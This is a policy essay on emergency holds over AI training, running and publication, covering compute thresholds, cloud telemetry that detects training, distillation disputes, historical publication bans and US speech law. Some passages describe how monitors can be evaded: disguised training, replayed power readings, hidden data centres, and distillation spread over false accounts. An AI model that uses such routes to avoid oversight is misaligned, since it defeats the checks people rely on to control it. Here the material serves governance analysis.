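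The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so few individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size would take two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which seemed a comfortable margin in November 2025. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a training run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP now gives the ability that took 10<sup>24</sup> then, and the same cluster could finish it in 73 days. The draft would also restrict research in order to slow that fall.

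Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They support it anyway because they think racing towards superintelligence is riskier. That judgement depends heavily on how likely one thinks catastrophe is.

A hold could also lead to a faster race once it ends, if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises a different proposal, in which the United States and China would pause software progress but continue to build data centres. If that deal collapsed after three years, Forethought argues, the countries would have about 100 times as much computing power and the race would restart at a much faster pace. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their draft, which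 lets existing chips stay in use but would also allow limits on new production. The problem is small for a short emergency hold, because at the growth rate in Forethought's example, developers would have about 14% more computing power after 30 days.

### What it takes to run a published model

To run a model at a useful speed, the user normally has to fit its weights into the memory of the *accelerators*, the specialised chips that do the calculations. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. With 80 gigabytes on each accelerator:

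1,400 / 80 = 17.5, so at least 18 accelerators

This leaves almost no room for the working memory the model needs for each conversation, and a busy service needs much more. The table gives the corresponding minimum for other versions and newer chips with more memory.

| Weights | Size | 80 GB chips | 141 GB chips | 192 GB chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 at exactly 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 | 10 | 8 |
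| Kimi K3 as published | 1,560 GB | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Compressed version, one day later | 929 GB | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Smallest later version | 540 GB | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 at 4 bits | 160 GB | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At the 2025 price, 18 H100s would cost about $560,000. A university, a medium-sized company, a well-funded criminal group or any government could afford that, but students, hobbyists and most petty criminals would have to rent.

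The draft treaty's limits on unmonitored clusters include a cap of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The 4-bit Kimi K3 exceeds that cap by 120 gigabytes, but the first compressed version fits easily. A distilled model can be smaller still. DistilBERT, for example, had 40% fewer parameters than the model it was trained to imitate. People can also keep some of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper, if they accept very slow answers.

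A running hold won't keep a large open model away from a determined group, but it can limit how many copies the group runs. A cloud company with 10,000 80-gigabyte accelerators has room for about 555 copies of Kimi K3 at 4 bits, while a gang with 18 has room for only one. Limiting copies matters a lot if the danger is an attack on thousands of companies at once, but hardly at all if one copy could help somebody plan a biological attack.

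### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies already record much of what an authority would ask for, because they need it to bill customers and catch fraud. Ansari lists the type and number of chips, hours used, power drawn, and network layout and traffic, all of which can be recorded without reading a customer's files.

These records can also show fairly well whether a customer is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine basic readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs, so a company that checked 10,000 such jobs would get roughly 300 false alarms. When training was disguised in the hardest ways, which the program had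 not seen before, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

How reliable the readings are depends heavily on who might be cheating. A customer who rents chips can disguise the work but normally can't alter the cloud company's readings. The data centre's owner controls the software that reports them, and could replay old readings from a harmless job.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to identify what a chip is doing by using a probe that an inspector clamps around its power cables. From five seconds of measurements, their program distinguished between training AI models, running them, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not used to develop it. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48% to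 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added another rule.

This is encouraging for training holds, since cheating seems to be detectable and to require a lot of resources. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters. An inspector would also need access to the building. The results might be quite different in a data centre with thousands of chips in constant communication.

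The evidence for a running hold is much weaker. The power readings show that a chip is running some model, but the order bans a particular one, and Kimi K3 may look much like a harmless model of the same size in those readings. Rahman and Tajdari describe another system, WAVE, which identified types of running model with 87% to 93% accuracy. However, it made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, so a cloud company could use it for spot checks at most.

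Customers could instead prove what they are running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes confidential computing, in which secure hardware can confirm certain facts about a job without revealing the code or data. A cloud company might ask for proof that a large job is not running the listed model. An honest hospital could provide that proof if its chips supported the method and someone had already built the tools.

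Identity checks are also harder for running models than for training them. A training customer typically books a large cluster for weeks, while a finished model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or restricting running models. Commercial technology already existed for 15, but he judged none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

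Some proposals would build the limit into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop training above a threshold through licensing, chip supply or hardware settings. Ansari reports estimates of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering on the chip, and another four years before enough machines have it. An emergency clause passed now would therefore have to rely on cloud records and inspectors.

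### Lawful work, hidden chips and moves abroad

Shutting down a whole cluster is the bluntest compute hold and the easiest to verify. Under the draft treaty, if inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. This would also stop a hospital's image analysis or a bank's fraud checks if they shared the cluster. Wherever it can, an authority should limit the hold to a named job or customer, so that the owner can keep earning money from the other chips and is less likely to fight the order. It should use a full shutdown only when an owner refuses access or has falsified records.

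Even a narrow hold depends on records that some people will not want a government to have. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a related plan in which data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. It usefully distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the new powers that enforcing it can justify. Reporting a few hundred large training runs gives officials little reason to look into people's private lives. A running hold could give them a reason to look at what ordinary customers ask a model, so the clause should forbid that. It should also require cloud companies to delete the extra records when the hold ends, unless a court needs them.

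Hidden data centres limit both training holds and running holds. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A hidden site with 100 would need over three years for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it could run five copies of Kimi K3 today. Barnett adds that smuggled chips leave few records, that governments may stockpile chips or keep them at military sites, and that developers are learning to spread one training run across several small clusters. For now, a training hold can reach nearly all of the largest training runs, and a running hold can reach the big commercial services.

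A developer under a hold can also move the work to another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a 30-day hold would use up a sixth of the lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring countries without certified AI rules from importing advanced chips. This would penalize countries that became refuges for developers, but the effect would take years because the chips already there would keep working.

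American export limits can restrict China's supply of new chips, but they can't stop a run on chips that a Chinese lab already has. The think tank CEPA notes that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American plants can, but expects the limits to gain only a few years. That is a long time compared with a 30-day hold, but Washington would still need Beijing to order Moonshot to stop a run.

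## Restricting methods that can be published

A developer with enough chips can reproduce a rival's capability without having the rival's weights. It may read the method in a paper, hire someone who has used it, or distil the rival's model. Sometimes it only needs to learn that the capability is possible, because its researchers then know which of many doubtful ideas deserves computing power.

An order can delay a paper because a paper has an author and a publication date. Trade secret law can sometimes stop a departing employee from handing over a technique, but it doesn't stop a rival from working it out independently. Competitors that have tried a product also know that it works, and an order can't remove that knowledge.

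### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published test scores but revealed little about how it had built the model. It said in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

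DeepSeek opened a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement, it published the weights of R1 and a paper explaining the method. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. The main method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded correct answers, and the model learned to reason at length and check its own work.

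OpenAI soon said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that the web pages in their training data probably included some text from OpenAI's models. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 in a similar way to R1 and released it on the same day. Most likely, several laboratories were already close, and OpenAI's announcement persuaded them to put more effort into an approach they now knew would work.

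After DeepSeek published its paper, the method spread almost as fast as a weights file would. Within a week, a Berkeley group had reproduced the main effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30.

An emergency order in September 2024 forbidding OpenAI to publish the method behind o1 would have had no effect, since OpenAI was already keeping it secret. To slow DeepSeek down, an American authority would have had to hide the fact that o1 worked, which means keeping o1 off the market.

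### Did Moonshot distil Fable 5?

In July 2026, the government science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, joked in reply that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July.

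Xia's count leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was available before the US government's order shut it down. Adding them gives about 18 days of access, which hardly changes the argument. A developer could still have used Fable 5's answers on a model that was nearly finished.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, doubts even this. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that developers mostly use distillation early in refining a model. The developer collects good answers to around a million prompts, including the teacher model's written reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. It then has to generate and filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning. Given the dates, he thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, though it could help later models.

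Researchers also said in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) that the accusation lacked evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. The claim that Kimi K3 owes its abilities to Fable 5 is therefore hard to believe. It is more plausible that Moonshot used earlier Claude models, or collected Fable 5's answers for its next model, but the public evidence doesn't settle either point.

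A clause meant to stop copying by distillation would have to apply to the company that hosts the teacher model, and that company would have to act while the copying is going on.

Stopping developers from training on another model's answers is difficult because their traffic can look ordinary. If a developer spread a million prompts over 1,000 false accounts and 18 days, each account would send about 56 a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. Hiding the model's reasoning should help more than counting requests. Lambert thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning, although he says developers have found ways to extract it.

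Even if the best hosted models were perfectly protected, developers could still distil other models. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from, and that open models may be easier to distil because researchers can modify them. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more to a model's ability. If he is right, an order against distillation would delay the spread of capabilities less each year.

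### Three earlier attempts to stop publication

Governments have tried to stop the publication of dangerous methods before. The clearest American case began in early 1979, when the monthly magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government learned of the article, and on 9 March a federal judge temporarily blocked its publication.

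That was early enough to stop the magazine, but much of the information was already available. During the case, a researcher found government reports with sensitive details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, because officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then wrote his own account of the bomb and sent copies to newspapers. A small Wisconsin paper printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. The hold had lasted a little over six months, and it ended because Hansen, who was not part of the case, had worked out much the same information.

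Daniel Bernstein's dispute over encryption took far longer. Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption method called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper describing it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

The refusal came in 1992, a year after a free encryption program called PGP had begun spreading abroad. Anyone who heard the idea behind Snuffle could also rebuild it, because it turned a hash function, a kind of program that the export rules didn't restrict, into a way of encrypting messages. The dispute still continued until the government relaxed its rules, soon after Bernstein won on appeal in 1999.

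The encryption rules did have some effect on companies. In the 1990s, American software firms sold weakened versions of their web browsers abroad because they couldn't get licences to export the strong ones. The rules restricted products with an identifiable seller but didn't stop ideas from spreading, and controls on AI would probably have roughly the same result.

The third case involved H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier described his results at a conference that September. In December, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals delayed publication, although the board could only advise them.

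The Dutch government had a stronger tool. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days. By then the American board had reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, partly because nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, four and six months after the board's request. A Dutch court later agreed that the licence rule applied, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the rule applied.

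In January 2012 about 40 flu scientists themselves took a more useful step by announcing a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they extended to about a year while governments wrote safety rules. The pause stopped new results from appearing, although it didn't take back what the two teams had already learned. It was practical because few laboratories could do the work and their leaders knew one another. A pause on a training method that a student can try for $30 would be much harder to organise.

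### What American courts allow

The First Amendment makes the United States one of the hardest places to stop a paper from being published. Mark and Scher distinguish a ban on publishing particular material from a licensing system, which lets people publish if they first get permission. Both are prior restraints, but courts treat bans much more harshly.

The main test for banning publication comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought a hydrogen bomb article met that test, but no higher court reviewed his decision.

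The government would have a much weaker case for restricting a paper on AI training. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative dangers would be enough, and they wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. An authority would have more evidence now, since attackers have used open models. But that evidence wouldn't prove that a particular paper will cause harm, especially if its readers also need data and thousands of chips. The case for restricting a working recipe for a pandemic virus would be stronger.

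Courts ask for four safeguards in a licensing system. The law must set clear standards for approval, officials must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. If Congress made the American review of frontier models compulsory, the review's classified threshold would probably fail the requirement for clear standards.

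The test a court applies also depends on what the rule targets. If the rule singles out certain ideas or subjects, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. If the rule regulates something other than the message, the government only has to show an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule about biological weapons could pass even strict scrutiny. They cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching skills, even peaceful ones, to designated terrorist groups. The Court did not require proof of a planned attack.

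These rules apply differently to papers, source code and weights. A research paper is plainly speech. Source code is a mixed case because programmers read it to understand ideas and computers run it. Rozenshtein notes that an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Object code, which normally only computers read, has weaker protection.

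### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein groups model weights with object code because engineers don't exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers. Even an expert has to run a model or analyse it with other software to learn anything from the file. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, he argues that a padlock isn't speech just because handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works. Otherwise, every object would be speech.

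He allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. A ban might also keep people from using a model at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would interfere with players' rights even if the game's code isn't speech. But most people use hosted models, so he thinks they rarely need the weights.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that developers make editorial choices when they select and weight the enormous collection of writing used to train a model. A model trained only on one news channel's transcripts, for example, will describe the world differently from one trained on a rival's. The Supreme Court protects that kind of editorial choice even when software carries it out. In his view, a model can be protected even though people can't read the numbers that make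 it up, because they can't read the grooves on a music disc either. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related case for protecting a model's answers, and adds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source.

The disc comparison is weaker than it looks because a model produces text that nobody chose, including answers its developer tried to prevent, whereas a disc only plays back what somebody recorded. Paradis is more convincing about the danger of abuse. A government with full discretion over licensing weights might refuse a model because of its politics, and China already checks whether models express approved ideas.

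The dispute matters less if a hold depends on what a model can do. An essay in Lawfare argues that a limit on weights with dangerous capabilities is lawful because it targets their function, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits, even on source code. A test of whether a model can break into a network gives the same result whatever views appear in the model's output. Paradis accepts that national security rules sometimes survive strict scrutiny. But *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open weights.

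A drafter can't know whether courts will treat weights as speech, so it is sensible to give a release hold the four licensing safeguards that apply to speech. The hold should end automatically if the government can't defend it. The clause should leave papers and ordinary source code out of the definition of a release, because including them would gain little time and would give a court a reason to strike down the whole scheme.

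### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Two companies recently held back their methods, although no such law required it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

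The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods based on different mathematics and designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

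Anthropic had taken a different approach in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication helped other cryptographers without giving criminals a usable attack. The December findings, however, concern cryptography in use today.

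That hold has a natural end, because once a bank or government department has replaced the weak cryptography, publishing the method no longer endangers its new messages. Replacement had also started before anyone found these flaws. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to post-quantum methods was already under way (quoted in Willison, 2026).

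Some old devices never get an update, and a spy agency that has stored encrypted messages could still read them years later if the weakness exposes them. A rival may also find the same flaws first. Two companies found them separately within months, which strongly suggests that others can. If foreign developers are four to seven months behind, as open-weight models have been on cyberattack skills, they could find the flaws between early April and early July 2027, or sooner, since the discoveries came before the statement. That would be about when Anthropic and OpenAI finish their switch, and well before most of the internet does. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured the lag for this kind of mathematics.

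The announcement may shorten that time, much as the announcement of o1 did for reasoning models. A foreign laboratory now knows that there is something to find, and that it lies outside the post-quantum standards. The companies could hardly have avoided revealing this, because people don't replace working systems without a reason.

The warning was poorly coordinated at first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the National Security Agency that day called the discoveries a significant threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets for a week before the companies and the government issued statements together. An authority that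 helps to hold a method should agree on one public message beforehand.

The Rupture Brief also raises the concern that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming confined to two companies and a few officials. The concern is fair because the National Security Agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and may have its own reasons to prolong the secrecy. An independent group of cryptographers with access to the findings could check whether the hold on publication still helps defenders.

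### Which methods an authority can hold

Most AI methods have no date after which a fix will stop them from working. DeepSeek's recipe for training a reasoning model doesn't exploit a flaw that somebody can repair, so it will work as well in ten years as it does now. A technique for removing an open model's safeguards will also keep working on the copies people already have, because those copies will never receive a fix. Holding back such a method only delays its spread, and the authority has to decide what it wants done during the delay.

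| Method | Who can hold it | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in a system that its owners can replace | The finder, with the government and the system's makers | Until the important systems have changed, or someone else publishes the flaw |
| A way around a hosted model's safeguards | The finder and the developer | Usually days or weeks, until the developer fixes it |
| An unpublished training technique | The developer | Until rivals work it out, about four months for o1 |
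| A biological method that few laboratories can carry out | Researchers, their funders and journals | Months, or longer if the laboratories agree to stop the work |
| A hosted model's answers | The developer | Only until a customer has collected them |
| A published method | Nobody | – |

The developer or discoverer has the most control over the release of nearly everything in the table. A compulsory order is therefore less useful for methods than for weights, and in the United States it is also more likely to fail in court. The law can still help people who voluntarily withhold a method. It can give them an official to report to in confidence, let competitors discuss a shared flaw without breaking competition law, and protect researchers who delay a paper from losing credit. In return, people who withhold a method should name a review date and the event that will end the hold.

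If a government orders a hold on a method, it should plan to lift the order as soon as the method appears elsewhere. Otherwise the original researcher would be almost the only person unable to discuss it, as Morland would have been if the government had continued its case after September 1979. If the method needs large computing clusters, the authority can then issue orders to data centres, which can still have some effect after the method is public.
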